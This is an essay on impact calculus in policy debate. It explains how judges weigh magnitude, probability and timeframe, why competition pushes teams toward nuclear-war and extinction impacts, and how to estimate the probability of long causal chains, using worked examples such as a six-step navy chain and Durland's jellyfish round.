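# Impact calculus in policy debate and the inflation of extinction scenarios

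## How policy debates are judged and how impacts are compared

In policy debate, which is common in American high schools and colleges, two teams of two students argue over whether a government should adopt a particular policy. By the end of a round, the judge often believes the policy would do some good and some harm, and has to decide which matters more. An *impact* is the final good or bad consequence that a team claims, and *impact calculus* is argument about whose impacts should count for more and why. *Lesson 10*, from a course by the National Speech & Debate Association, the main national body for high school debate, describes impact calculus as arguably the most important skill for winning rounds. Critics inside and outside the activity object that impact calculus rewards long causal chains ending in nuclear war or human extinction. Whether they are right depends partly on how judges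 evaluate such chains.

### The format of a round

The affirmative team supports a *resolution*, a broad statement about what the government should do, by proposing a *plan*, a specific policy that falls under it. The negative team opposes the plan. Debaters argue one resolution all year and take both sides of it during a tournament, so a student may argue in one round that a plan would start a war and defend a similar plan in another.

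Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), each of the four students gives an eight-minute constructive speech, which builds arguments, and a five-minute rebuttal, which contests arguments already made. Three minutes of cross-examination follow each constructive. Each team also has eight minutes of preparation time to use between speeches. Only cross-examination separates the negative's second constructive from its first rebuttal, so the affirmative then has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of speaking. In the final rebuttals, according to Snider's *A Policy Debate*, each side selects its winning issues and weighs them.

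Most of the evidence consists of *cards*, which are passages quoted from published sources. The National Speech & Debate Association expects debaters to read them word for word, with the author and year, and discourages paraphrase. The judge tracks the debate on a *flow sheet*, a page with a column for each speech, on which an argument and the replies to it run from left to right. A gap in a row shows that someone failed to answer an argument. The National Democratic Institute (NDI), which teaches the format to young political activists, counts 20 or 30 claims even in a simple round.

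An unanswered, or "dropped", argument can decide the round, because by convention it stands. The *General Debate Judge Guide* says judges should treat it as valid even if they personally disagree with it, because pointing out errors is the other team's job. *Impacts*, a guide from the Cross Examination Debate Association (CEDA), a college organisation, says judges take whatever a team concedes as true. *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs*, written for the Christian debate league NCFCA, cautions that a team can ignore a lesser argument and still win if a more important one outweighs it. But a judge who correctly follows the convention may have to count a claim in full in the final comparison, even if a specialist would find it ridiculous, because the other team ran out of time to answer it.

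### The parts of a disadvantage

The negative relies mainly on the *disadvantage*, an argument that the plan would cause a harm that would not otherwise happen. The textbook *The Code of the Debater*, by Alfred Snider of the University of Vermont, gives an everyday example in which the affirmative wants the government to pay for preventive bridge repairs.

The *link* connects the plan to its first effect, which is enormous spending on repairs. *Internal links* connect that effect to the impact. To pay for the repairs, politicians cut welfare and food stamps first, because those programmes have weak constituencies. The *impact* is more suffering and malnutrition, especially among children. The negative also needs *uniqueness*, the claim that the harm is not already on its way. If legislators are going to cut food stamps anyway, repairing the bridges makes no difference.

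DebateUS's *1NC — Disadvantages* says the negative must win every part of a disadvantage, so the affirmative can defeat it by refuting any one part. It can argue that bonds would pay for the repairs (no link), or that the cuts are coming regardless (not unique). It can also *turn* the disadvantage by arguing that the plan prevents the harm or that the supposed harm is a benefit. For example, it could argue that good bridges help the economy grow and raise tax revenue, so nobody needs to cut food stamps, or that welfare breeds dependency, so cutting it would help the poor. Making both of these arguments is a mistake, because together they imply that the plan prevents something good.

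DebateUS illustrates the same parts with a plan for Arctic development that crowds out China. In this example, China loses prestige and attacks Taiwan as a result, and the war goes nuclear. The structure doesn't limit how bad the last step can be.

### Magnitude, probability, timeframe and reversibility

Suppose that both teams have something left standing at the end. Debaters then compare impacts on four main criteria.

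*Magnitude* is the size of a harm. Snider gives the example of a plan to put bright blinking lights on the backs of cars. The lights would prevent 4,000 deaths, but the negative shows that they would also cause 5,000 by making drivers feel safer and drive more recklessly. If the judge accepts both figures, the negative wins on magnitude alone. Some coaches distinguish *scope*, the number of people harmed, from how badly each person is harmed.

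*Probability* is how likely the harm is. In one of CEDA's examples, the affirmative warns of nuclear terrorism and the negative warns of climate change. Both sides claim their harm would cause extinction, so comparing the size of the harms doesn't favor either side. The negative argues that climate change is more likely because science can verify it, while terrorists would first have to be given, steal or build a bomb.

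*Timeframe* is how soon the harm arrives, and it can reverse the ranking of the same two dangers. If terrorists may strike soon and the worst of climate change comes in 2100, CEDA advises dealing with terrorism first, because there are still decades to find another remedy for climate change. A commenter on *some notes on impacts* (2011), a post on the debate coaches' blog The 3NR, argued that timeframe is "really just a probability argument". That seems mostly right, since a distant harm is easier to discount when more things can intervene before it arrives. The commenter also noted the common mistake of assuming that if Congress votes next week, global trade will collapse next week.

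*Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo the harm. DebateUS's *Weighing* illustrates this with nuclear weapons sharing among European Union countries. Governments can later scale back a security posture that turns out badly, but they cannot take back a mistaken launch. When two harms look equally large and likely, avoiding the permanent one takes priority.

Some teaching materials leave out reversibility. The National Speech & Debate Association's lesson teaches a "big three" of magnitude, timeframe and probability, and the *High School Open Curriculum Guide* teaches the same three under the mnemonic "MR. T", with "risk" for probability. Debaters can still argue reversibility under magnitude, because a permanent harm is to that extent a larger one.

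### When one impact swallows another

A team can also try to avoid the comparison by arguing that its impact includes or causes the other side's. The National Speech & Debate Association's lesson plan *Impact Calculus* gives the standard example. The affirmative claims that its plan slows global warming. The negative replies that the plan would wreck the economy, and that poorer countries would then turn to cheaper, dirtier fuels. If the judge agrees, the affirmative can no longer weigh warming against economic decline, because its own plan would make warming worse. Debaters say that the disadvantage "turns the case". A weaker version holds that one impact *subsumes* another. For example, a team comparing climate change with global poverty might argue that climate change already includes part of the poverty, because floods destroy homes and make people poor.

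The 3NR calls turning the case the most overrated argument in debate. Its author could not remember a round in which a judge accepted it after the affirmative had answered it, and blamed its far-fetched causal chains. In one example, a failed trade agreement with South Korea weakens American leadership on trade, which weakens the World Trade Organization and, several steps later, destabilizes Afghanistan. A commenter replied that shorter versions are much easier to win, such as the argument that an economic collapse would undermine an advantage that depends on growth.

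Even when this argument succeeds, it may not give the negative a reason to win. CEDA considers a round in which the affirmative claims its plan would stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and the negative shows that the plan would help elect a president who lets North Korea build them. Since North Korea gets the weapons with or without the plan, that harm doesn't favor either side, and the negative needs another impact to break the tie.

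### Expected loss

The usual way to combine size and likelihood is to multiply them:

expected loss = probability × magnitude

A one-in-ten chance of losing 500 lives counts as an expected loss of 50. The *expected value* of a policy is the sum of its outcomes, good and bad, each multiplied by its probability. Snider thinks many judges decide in roughly this way, and his figure of 4,000 lives for the car lights comes from a similar calculation. Rear-end collisions kill 10,000 people a year, existing measures fail to prevent 80 percent of those deaths, and the plan would prevent half of the remainder (10,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4,000). The 5,000 deaths on the other side are not multiplied by a probability, though the harms claimed in most disadvantages should be.

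Here is an invented example with a discount on both sides. A plan has a 90 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives, which is an expected 9,000. The negative persuades the judge that the plan would also add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a war that kills 8 billion people. One thousandth of 8 billion is 8 million. The disadvantage outweighs the plan by almost 900 to one, although the plan would very probably save the 10,000 and almost certainly not cause the war. For the plan to win, the added chance of war, *p*, has to satisfy

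*p* × 8,000,000,000 < 9,000

which puts it below about 1.1 in a million.

The affirmative gains almost nothing here by strengthening its own case. Even if the plan were certain to save the 10,000, the threshold would rise only to 1.25 in a million. Ordinary doubt about the disadvantage isn't enough either. The 3NR advises treating even a good impact card as a one-in-four chance, since its author will have written "could" or "may", and then attacking the link. Halving the link's probability as well would cut the risk to one-eighth of what the negative claimed. This approach works well when the impacts are of similar size, but in this example it still leaves a million expected deaths against 9,000 lives. A turn would help the affirmative far more, because if the judge came to believe that the plan *lowers* the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points, the judge would count 8 million expected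 deaths as prevented by the plan.

CEDA describes judges who rank the criteria instead of multiplying them. For example, a plan might have a 1 percent chance of preventing nuclear terrorism that would certainly end in extinction, while the disadvantage is that nuclear weapons would certainly spread, with a 1 percent chance that this ends in extinction. Multiplying gives a tie, at 1 percent each. A judge who puts magnitude first breaks the tie by voting affirmative, and one who puts probability first breaks it by voting negative, each ignoring half of the information.

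The percentages can also measure two different things. CEDA suggests thinking of the judge as a calculator who assesses the percentage of each argument that a team has won, so an extinction impact that the other team didn't answer beats one it answered feebly, 100 percent to 99. That percentage describes how the debate went, whereas the 0.1 points in the war example are a claim about the world. Tripp Rebrovick, a Harvard debate figure quoted at length by a commenter on the 3NR post, objected to mixing the two. He argued that either there is a link or there isn't, and that "risk" should refer only to the likelihood of something actually happening. A judge who follows Rebrovick can reject a bad disadvantage completely, but one who turns every weak argument into a small percentage will nearly always have some risk left over, and even a small risk becomes a large impact when multiplied by 8 billion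 lives.

### Values without a common scale

The formula also works only if both magnitudes are in the same unit. If the plan instead had a 90 percent chance of protecting the privacy of 50 million people, the judge would have to weigh the privacy of 45 million people against 8 million expected deaths, with no rate for converting one into the other.

David Cheshier, then director of debate at Georgia State University, wrote about rounds that weigh rights against war in *Is It More Important to Protect Rights or Avert War?* (2001), during a season when the debate topic was privacy. He calls these values "essentially incommensurable", meaning that they share no basis for comparison, and complains that decisions about them often look arbitrary. Some judges go with the more eloquent final speech. More often, they ignore probability and compare the last card on each side as if both teams had won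 their arguments completely, then conclude that nuclear war is the worst thing imaginable and must be avoided at all costs. Some debaters also exploit the convention on dropped arguments by hiding in their opening speech a rule that rights always come first, then announcing later that the other team conceded it.

Teams defending rights often read from *The Tyranny of Survival* (1973) by the ethicist Daniel Callahan, who warned that valuing survival can wipe out every other value. He wrote that governments and movements that invoke survival are ready to suppress any "rights, liberties or dignities". His examples included the wartime internment of Japanese Americans and the Nazi claim to be saving the Aryan race. Teams use the passage to argue that the negative's appeal to war is an example of this danger. Their opponents often answer by citing Jonathan Schell, who held that the stakes of extinction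 are infinite.

Cheshier thinks that debaters oversimplify Callahan. Callahan called total human extinction a "chimera", but he did not want anyone to ignore threats to survival. He wanted a balance, starting by trying to sort real threats from imaginary ones, and a negative team that raises a risk of war is arguably just adding something to weigh. Cheshier also defends the obvious retort that nobody would have rights in an irradiated world. He finds it usually unpersuasive when stated bluntly, but no less sophisticated than Callahan's point as debaters use it. Each argument expresses one value in terms of the other, since suppressing rights for the sake of survival ends up threatening all rights, and so does neglecting survival.

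The retort is right that survival is necessary for rights, since the dead have none. But it does not follow that any increase in the risk of death, however small, outweighs a guaranteed loss of rights among people who will very likely go on living. Callahan's warning has a similar weakness, since one intrusive law is far from the loss of every liberty. Even when both sides argue in terms of rights, they still have to compare how likely each disaster is.

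CEDA describes an easier way to get a common scale, in which both teams' arguments end in the same impact. For example, a team arguing that economic inequality is itself a form of violence adds a card to support the claim that this violence leads to extinction, so the team can no longer lose on magnitude.

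## Why competition favours nuclear war and extinction scenarios

Debaters can usually extend an argument from an ordinary harm to extinction by reading an extra card or two, and they don't have to believe the result. The usual way of weighing impacts rewards them for making this extension, and the structure of a round makes the resulting chain hard to defeat completely.

### Why chains grow

Suppose a disadvantage ends in a regional war that would kill a million people, and the judge gives the whole chain of events a 2 percent chance. The expected loss is 20,000 lives. The negative then uses a card to argue that the war could escalate until it kills all 8 billion people. If the judge accepts a one-in-four chance of escalation, the expected loss rises to about 40 million, 2,000 times the original figure. Even a one-in-8,000 chance of escalation would double the original figure.

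More generally, replacing a smaller impact with a larger one pays whenever

*q* > *M*₁ / *M*₂

where *q* is the chance that the smaller harm leads to the larger one, and *M*₁ and *M*₂ are their sizes. The probability of everything earlier in the chain cancels out, so a team with a feeble link gains by the same factor as a team with a strong one. The extra step costs a few seconds of speaking time, and if the opponents refute it, the team still has its regional war.

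The opponents would have to cut the probability by the same factor of two thousand to cancel the gain, and ordinary objections seldom reduce it that much. The opponents will usually find it easier to read an extinction card of their own. The escalation stops there because extinction already kills everyone, so a team can claim a higher death toll only by counting people not yet born.

Since both teams do this, neither gains much from it. Scott Phillips, a co-founder of The 3NR, described the result in the 2011 post on the site. In the average debate he saw, each team had read three or more extinction impacts by the final rebuttals. He thought comparing magnitudes was useless by that point, unless one team's card was much better, one team had only a regional conflict, or a card directly ranked one catastrophe above another, such as biological warfare above nuclear war. If every team stopped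 at recessions and regional wars, the same teams would probably win most of the same rounds, but a team that did so alone would be at a serious disadvantage.

The year-long topic also encourages teams to reuse the same endings. A negative team doesn't know which plan it will meet, so it prepares arguments that fit almost any plan. *DebateSum* (Roush and Balaji, 2020), a collection of 187,386 pieces of debate evidence, describes popular arguments that debaters design for use on any topic and by either side. A disadvantage about the economy works well for this because the team can keep its last few cards all year and look only for a new link. Phillips objected that the link is the part most closely tied to the topic, and so the part students are supposed to be learning about. The argument over the last step often consisted of just one card listing disasters and another with the reply "not always".

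### How a weak chain survives the round

An obvious reply to an extinction claim is to deny that the last step would happen, which debaters call *impact defence*. This can backfire. A commenter on The 3NR gave the example of a team that claims to prevent an environmental collapse. If the opponents reply only with four or five cards about the environment's resilience, they concede all the earlier steps, and the last step starts to look likelier than it should. If a fair-minded listener would have given the earlier steps a 5 percent chance together, conceding them multiplies the risk by twenty. The resilience cards then have to cut the probability of the last step to less than a twentieth of its original value to bring the overall risk below the listener's original estimate.

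A team can also read more impacts than its opponents have time to answer. Phillips had judged rounds in which the negative attached between four and ten impacts to a single disadvantage. The affirmative's next speech lasts only five minutes, and the negative can then abandon any impact that was answered well and keep the rest without penalty. Phillips therefore advised attacking a step near the start of the chain, since all the impacts depend on it. One commenter preferred a turn, such as an argument that the plan *helps* the economy. That may well be good strategy, but it adds another catastrophe to the round.

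Many judges weigh whatever risk remains using an approach that debaters call *offense/defense*. Offense is a reason to vote for one's own side, and defense only weakens the other side's reasons. On a strict version of this approach, defense never reduces a risk to zero, so a badly damaged extinction claim can still outweigh the plan. Ethos Debate, a debate coaching site, gives the example of a chain in which lost political capital sinks a trade deal, which leads to a recession, a Chinese challenge to America and nuclear war. The people quoted in the cards would laugh at it, but some judges accept it on the grounds that the other team "didn't 100% refute that slim possibility".

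Other judges are stricter. Phillips partly defended offense/defense in a separate post. Another judge, in a judging philosophy on SpeechWire, calls it helpful for comparing risks but adds that "risk can be reduced to zero". Cheshier considered "war outweighs" a popular strategy in 2001, but he thought most judges would not let the assertion alone decide a round. Another commenter on The 3NR thought that over 90 percent of debates came down to comparing small risks, yet often heard other judges on the panel describe those risks as very large or nearly certain.

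Debaters also have some influence over who judges them. In *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, a former high school debater explains that teams rank the judges before a tournament and an algorithm tries to assign them judges they ranked highly. Teams that rely on long causal chains can therefore give low rankings to judges who dismiss such arguments.

### "Try or die"

Some debaters use *try or die* reasoning to argue that the judge doesn't need to compare probabilities. They say extinction is coming unless the judge acts, so any chance of preventing it beats doing nothing. A patient who will certainly die without an operation might reasonably accept one that works 1 percent of the time.

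The reasoning is sound if the premise is true, but debaters often accept very weak proof of the premise. Phillips complained that once the negative had a "conceded extinction impact", it was "try or die" for the negative, and it no longer mattered how much of its own case the affirmative won. But a conceded card on economic decline and nuclear war proves at most that a decline would lead to war. The negative still has to win its link and uniqueness. In the medical example, conceding the card is like agreeing that the disease is fatal without establishing that the patient has it.

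A commenter replied to Phillips, perhaps jokingly, that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". That idea came into debate from Schell's writing on nuclear war in the 1980s. The idea doesn't help a judge in the rounds Phillips describes, because if both teams have several extinction impacts, the expected loss is infinite on both sides and the judge can't choose between them.

### The Clinton disadvantage and keyword search

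David Berube, a debate coach at the University of South Carolina, attacked long causal chains in *Debunking Mini-Max Reasoning* (2000). One of his examples is the "Clinton" disadvantage, which starts with President Clinton shifting his attention to Nigeria, passes through the Golan Heights and ends in nuclear winter.

A debater can easily fill in the middle steps from the news of the time. Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967, and in early 2000 Clinton was personally mediating between the two countries. If Nigeria distracted him, the talks might fail, which might lead to war between Israel and Syria. Most experts believe Israel has nuclear weapons, so the war might turn nuclear, and smoke from burning cities might then block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. The debater could probably find a respectable source for each of these claims, but none of those sources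 would have to believe that paying attention to Nigeria could cause a nuclear winter, because only the debater links the claims together.

Berube claimed that keyword search had made such chains easy to assemble. A debater who needs to connect the Golan Heights to nuclear war can search for both terms and quote whoever mentions them together, without reading the specialists who think the connection is far-fetched.

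According to *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024), debaters often write a card's *tag*, the one-line claim that introduces it, and then look for a passage that fits. They also choose which words of the passage to read aloud. *The Wild World of Policy Debate* shows a card whose author wrote that health policies "often fail" for a certain reason. The debater read only the highlighted words, which changed the claim to "policies fail". Cutting the same kind of qualification from a passage about war could turn a possibility into a prediction.

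Assembling a chain has become easier since Berube wrote. Debaters used to search through sometimes thousands of Word documents for a particular card. Now they use debate.cards, a search engine built by Roush and Balaji, to find cards by keyword, save them and download them as a formatted file, even during rounds.

Roush and Mezzetti (2023), in *DebateKG*, automated the building of these chains. The user supplies the first and last claims, and the software connects them through cards with similar wording or subject matter, without checking whether one event would cause the next. Their sample case starts with man-made global warming and ends, seven cards later, at "Air pollution causes extinction". Along the way, the chain includes a claim that warming prevents drought and famine, followed immediately by a claim that it wipes out marine life. Roush and Mezzetti had no data on which arguments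 were strong or likely to win, so they compared versions of the software by how few words a debater would have to read aloud, which is a sensible measure of speaking time but not of plausibility.

### How common extinction claims are

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many debate cards claim extinction or nuclear war. The archive that Roush and colleagues assembled is the obvious source, since it holds more than 3.5 million documents from 2014 to 2022, most of them from policy debate. They give totals by year, format and side, but not for these claims. Both cards they print as examples end in extinction, one through capitalism and the other through biodiversity loss. The biodiversity card has 122 duplicates in the archive, so it was clearly popular, but two examples can't show how common such cards are overall.

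Someone could make an estimate from a smaller set of 85,600 cards. Roush and colleagues used a language model to label these cards by features including the type and scope of the impact claimed, but they warn that nobody has checked the labels against expert judgment at scale. Even an accurate count wouldn't show how often extinction decides rounds, because teams prepare many cards they never read and read many impacts they later abandon.

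For now, the claim that extinction scenarios are common rests on testimony, namely Phillips's account from 2011 and the former debater's description of the 2016–17 season in *The Wild World of Policy Debate*. That season, teams had files of ready-made evidence both that Brexit would cause extinction and that it wouldn't. They very commonly argued that preventing extinction outweighs everything else, citing an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some teams whose own arguments relied on five-step chains accused their opponents of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. The debater recalled that hardly anyone challenged predictions about events years away, because everyone was making them.

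These accounts agree, and neither writer was an outsider with a grudge. But Phillips was writing for serious competitors, and the former debater was by some estimates among the top 20 in the country, so smaller local tournaments may be quite different.

There is even less evidence about the 2025 and 2026 seasons. In May 2026 the hosting platform Hugging Face removed the archive because it contained students' personal information, and it restored an anonymized version in July. Roush and colleagues say some of their critics were really worried that language models would write cases and find evidence for students who should be learning to do it themselves. If that happens, adding another step to a chain will take almost no effort, though finding an answer to it will also become easier.

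### Debate as a game

One defence of extinction scenarios is that debate is a game, and nobody expects a game to produce true forecasts. Snider had argued since the 1980s that debate is best understood as a game, and he returned to the idea in *Twenty Years of Gaming*, a 2003 forum edited by McGee. To critics who said debate was too important to be "just" a game, he replied that games can be important too, citing the World Cup. He also thought he was only describing what debate had already become. In his account, comparing the outcomes of policies is one of the game's "decision rules" for scoring a debate, and debaters can propose a different one. If so, extinction scenarios result from the current scoring, which participants could change.

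Steiner and Panetta (2021) defend policy debate because students repeatedly do intensive research and learn to build arguments from evidence. They also consider arguing both sides of a topic essential to protecting democratic principles when facts count for less than emotion. This defence can hold even when an argument's conclusion is ridiculous, since a student who researches the Clinton disadvantage may still learn a lot about Syria. It is less persuasive if the student spends the time on the same nuclear war cards every week, which is close to Phillips's complaint.

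Other critics worry about the habits debaters take away from the activity. Some object to what they call "flowsheet logic", the tendency to confuse answering an argument with refuting it. A bad answer fills the space on the flow sheet as well as a good one does. The former debater in *The Wild World of Policy Debate* describes judges voting for arguments they considered dumb because the other team had failed to reply. Debaters may also come to treat a quotation as proof, whatever its source, and to dismiss a sound objection because no quotation supports it.

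This seems a fair description of how some rounds are won. The evidence that the practice does lasting damage is much weaker, and consists mostly of former debaters' impressions of their friends. Many people who have never done policy debate argue the same way online, so debate may only give people practice in a habit they already have.

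## How probable a long causal chain is

A judge who wants to know whether an extinction scenario is plausible, and not just whether anyone answered it, has to estimate how likely the whole chain is. Berube, whose attack on long chains included the Clinton disadvantage, started with multiplication. If a chain has three steps and each has a probability of 0.10, the probability of the whole chain is

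0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Most listeners would guess higher, because each step sounds possible and a detailed story is easier to picture than a vague one. But every step a debater adds makes the full story less likely, or at best no more likely, even if it also makes the story more convincing.

### Conditional probability

Berube's multiplication gives the right answer only if each figure is a *conditional probability*, meaning the chance that a step happens given that all the earlier ones have happened. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

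P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose A is a border clash between two nuclear powers, B is a full-scale war between them, and C is a nuclear strike. War is much more likely once soldiers are shooting at each other, and a nuclear strike is much more likely during a war. Someone who considers each event separately will probably overlook this and choose low figures for all three, since wars are uncommon and nuclear strikes are rarer. If the clash has a probability of 0.10, war after a clash has a probability of 0.3, and a nuclear strike during that war has a probability of 0.2, the probability of the whole chain is 0.006, six times Berube's figure.

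Conditioning can also lower an estimate. Harrison Durland, a former high school debater who wrote about nuclear war disadvantages for Ethos Debate, complained that debaters judge each link as if nothing else were happening. In his example, US-China relations worsen, China becomes desperate, and a miscalculation leads to nuclear war. But policymakers can see where events are heading and may turn to diplomacy. A border clash that frightens both governments could therefore make the next step less likely than a debater would estimate from a card about their general hostility.

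### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to 1 in 64. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures he had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at about 75 percent, and he won it.

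The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to describe what he called the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them into a very small number. He thought people who did this usually failed to condition each stage on the earlier ones. Silver was probably picturing the weak candidate he believed in during 2015 instead of one who had already won four times. People also forget that there may be several ways to reach an outcome. The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.

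Yudkowsky's other complaint was that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look nearly impossible. The market price in March implied about a 90 percent chance for one of the remaining stages and 80 percent for the other. Without the market, anyone who proposed those figures would have sounded overconfident.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should estimate probabilities by multiplying the chances of successive stages, which seems too strong. Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, and he accepted that a low early estimate might have been reasonable. He gave as the worst example of the fallacy Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, will work. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because one was much more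 likely than the rest. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

Conditioning is hard to do well, even for someone who knows the rule. One commenter noted that Kaufman's estimates implied about a 3 percent chance of a body being frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone would develop the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to revise most of his roughly 30 probabilities to account for this.

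A similar dispute followed a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who estimated the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares objected that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will reach a total probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. His own quick estimates partly illustrate the problem. He got 77 percent with three steps and 69 percent with six, for roughly the same catastrophe.

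Carlsmith answered that some claims do require many separate things to happen. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone who refused to multiply the probabilities of these events would enormously overestimate the chance of the whole sequence.

The Clinton disadvantage is closer to the shark example than to Trump's nomination. It depends on a particular president losing interest in a particular negotiation, followed by a particular war. The negative also chose the steps itself, so it can hardly accuse a skeptic of adding unnecessary ones. It could fairly say that the plan might cause a war in other ways, and that a full estimate would include them. But it would have to exclude wars that would happen without the plan, and provide evidence for each new route. Soares points out that listing alternatives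 distorts an estimate upward. If someone gives each of six routes to an outcome a 50 percent chance, the probability that at least one happens is 63 in 64.

### How much a card proves

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps doesn't help if the evidence for a step is bad. Berube described several faults in such evidence that are easy to miss when a debater reads the cards in quick succession.

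Two sources may use the same word to mean different things. Suppose one author writes that a failed trade deal would cause "instability", meaning a few bad weeks on the stock market, and another writes that "instability" in Asia could lead to war, meaning riots and coups. A debater who links the two cards skips the step from a market fall to riots and coups. If only one market fall in twenty leads to riots and coups, the chain is twenty times less likely than it sounded.

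The authors may also never have intended their claims to be connected, as with the Clinton disadvantage, so each expert's authority covers only one step. And several sources may share an error. Five articles that all repeat one think tank's estimate provide about as much evidence as the estimate alone, so a judge who treats them as five independent confirmations will be far too confident. The other team can check for these faults in cross-examination by asking what the key word means in each source, whether any author makes the whole argument, and where the authors got their figures.

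Even a good card usually supports only a possibility, so The 3NR gives an impact that a card says "could" or "may" happen a probability of at most 1 in 4. If the link is 50 percent likely, the risk is at most 1 in 8.

There is some evidence on what people mean by words like "possible". *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) reviews experiments in which participants saw a chart of outcomes, such as how long computer batteries had lasted, and completed a sentence about what was "possible". They tended to choose an outcome at the top of the range that had happened only 5 to 10 percent of the time. But people who hear "possible" typically take it to mean about 50 percent. In an experiment on climate change, participants called a sea-level rise of 45 centimetres possible when the chart showed a 10 percent chance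 of it, and the same participants then estimated its chance at 50 percent.

If the people quoted in impact cards use "possible" in the same way, even 1 in 4 is too high. The participants were ordinary people predicting measurable quantities, though, and specialists writing about war may choose their words differently. When Juanchich and colleagues let participants pick their own expressions, most predicted a middling outcome instead of an extreme one, but they still overestimated its chances. So a judge has good reason to doubt any number drawn from the word "could", but doesn't have a better one to use instead.

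The 3NR's result is also far too high to take literally. If 20 policies each had a 1-in-8 chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war would be about 7 percent. Governments have adopted many thousands of policies since 1945 without a nuclear war, which Durland considers strong evidence that an ordinary reform would not start one now.

### A six-step example

Multiplying more modest estimates gives a much smaller risk. In this invented chain, Congress pays for the plan by cutting the navy's budget. Uniqueness is not an issue here because every event in the chain is assumed to happen only if the plan passes. The first column of figures gives the probability of each step if all the earlier ones have happened, and the second gives the probability that the step and all the earlier ones happen.

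| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Congress cuts the navy's budget | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The navy withdraws ships from a disputed sea | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| A rival power seizes an island there | 0.2 | 0.042 |
| The United States goes to war over the island | 0.1 | 0.0042 |
| The war turns nuclear | 0.02 | 0.000084 |
| The nuclear war kills everyone | 0.1 | 0.0000084 |

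The whole chain has a probability of 8.4 in a million, so the affirmative could correctly say that there is a more than 99.999 percent chance the disaster won't happen. But 8.4 in a million multiplied by 8 billion lives is 67,200 expected deaths, over seven times the 9,000 lives that the plan in the earlier example would be expected to save. Low probability alone therefore doesn't defeat the disadvantage, at least for a judge who uses expected value. The true total would be higher, because 67,200 leaves out deaths in wars that stop short of extinction.

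The historical record is less useful for checking this estimate than it was for checking a risk of 1 in 8. In this chain, the plan has an 84-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear war. A government could adopt a thousand such plans and still have about a 92 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war, so decades without one can't show that the estimate is too high.

However, the estimate is very sensitive to the probabilities chosen. If all six were 30 percent lower, so that 0.7 became 0.49, for example, the expected deaths would fall to about 7,900 and the plan would win. Nobody can tell a 10 percent chance of war over an imaginary island from a 7 percent chance. An affirmative team can therefore greatly reduce the estimate by finding a modest exaggeration at every step, but it would need to find all six, and the negative could just as easily argue that some of the figures are too low.

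### The jellyfish round

In a post for Ethos Debate, Durland describes the first round he judged. The affirmative wanted to give China robots that capture or kill jellyfish, because it said an excess of jellyfish was causing mass starvation and other harms. The negative argued that cooperating with China would tip the South China Sea dispute in China's favor. China would then become more aggressive and try to take more territory, and someone would miscalculate and cause a nuclear war. The negative then spent about 45 seconds reading evidence that a nuclear holocaust would be bad.

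The affirmative replied that this was absurd and unlikely. Durland agreed that it was unlikely but didn't think that was enough, since the affirmative couldn't reduce the probability to zero. He compared the choice to accepting a 3 percent chance of extinction in return for a guaranteed $30 billion. He might even have voted for the negative if it had admitted that war was improbable and argued that a small increase in the risk still wasn't worth taking.

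Durland was surprised that the affirmative never argued that its plan might also prevent a war. If the robots ended the starvation, China would be less desperate and so less likely to lash out. Working together on jellyfish might improve relations and make it easier to settle the territorial dispute. He applied the same reasoning to a film trailer in which Batman wants to destroy Superman because there is a small chance that Superman will turn on humanity. Superman might also save humanity from an asteroid, and trying to capture him could provoke the attack that Batman fears.

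This reply can reverse the result in the six-step example. Suppose the plan adds 8.4 in a million to the risk of extinction through the navy cuts, but also removes 8.0 in a million by improving relations with the rival power. The net increase is 0.4 in a million, or 3,200 expected deaths. Because the plan saves 9,000 lives, the affirmative now wins the comparison without refuting any step of the negative's chain.

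### Whether the risks cancel out

The two risks have to be very close for this to work. With 9,000 lives counted in the plan's favor, a plan that adds a risk of 8.4 in a million must also prevent a risk of at least about 7.3 in a million. If it prevented only half of what it adds, the net loss would still be 33,600 lives. Durland advises debaters to find "some kind of reasoning that the opposite is the case", but a plausible story about better relations doesn't show that the benefit is 87 percent as large as the harm. Both sides need evidence for their causal chains, whether the chain leads to peace or war, and Berube's objections apply to both.

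When nobody knows which of two effects is larger, it is sometimes reasonable for a judge to treat them as equal. Cheshier jokes about a person who can't get dressed because putting on either shoe first might very slightly raise the risk of nuclear war. Any story about how starting with the left shoe could lead to war works equally well for the right, so there is no reason to think that either choice is more dangerous.

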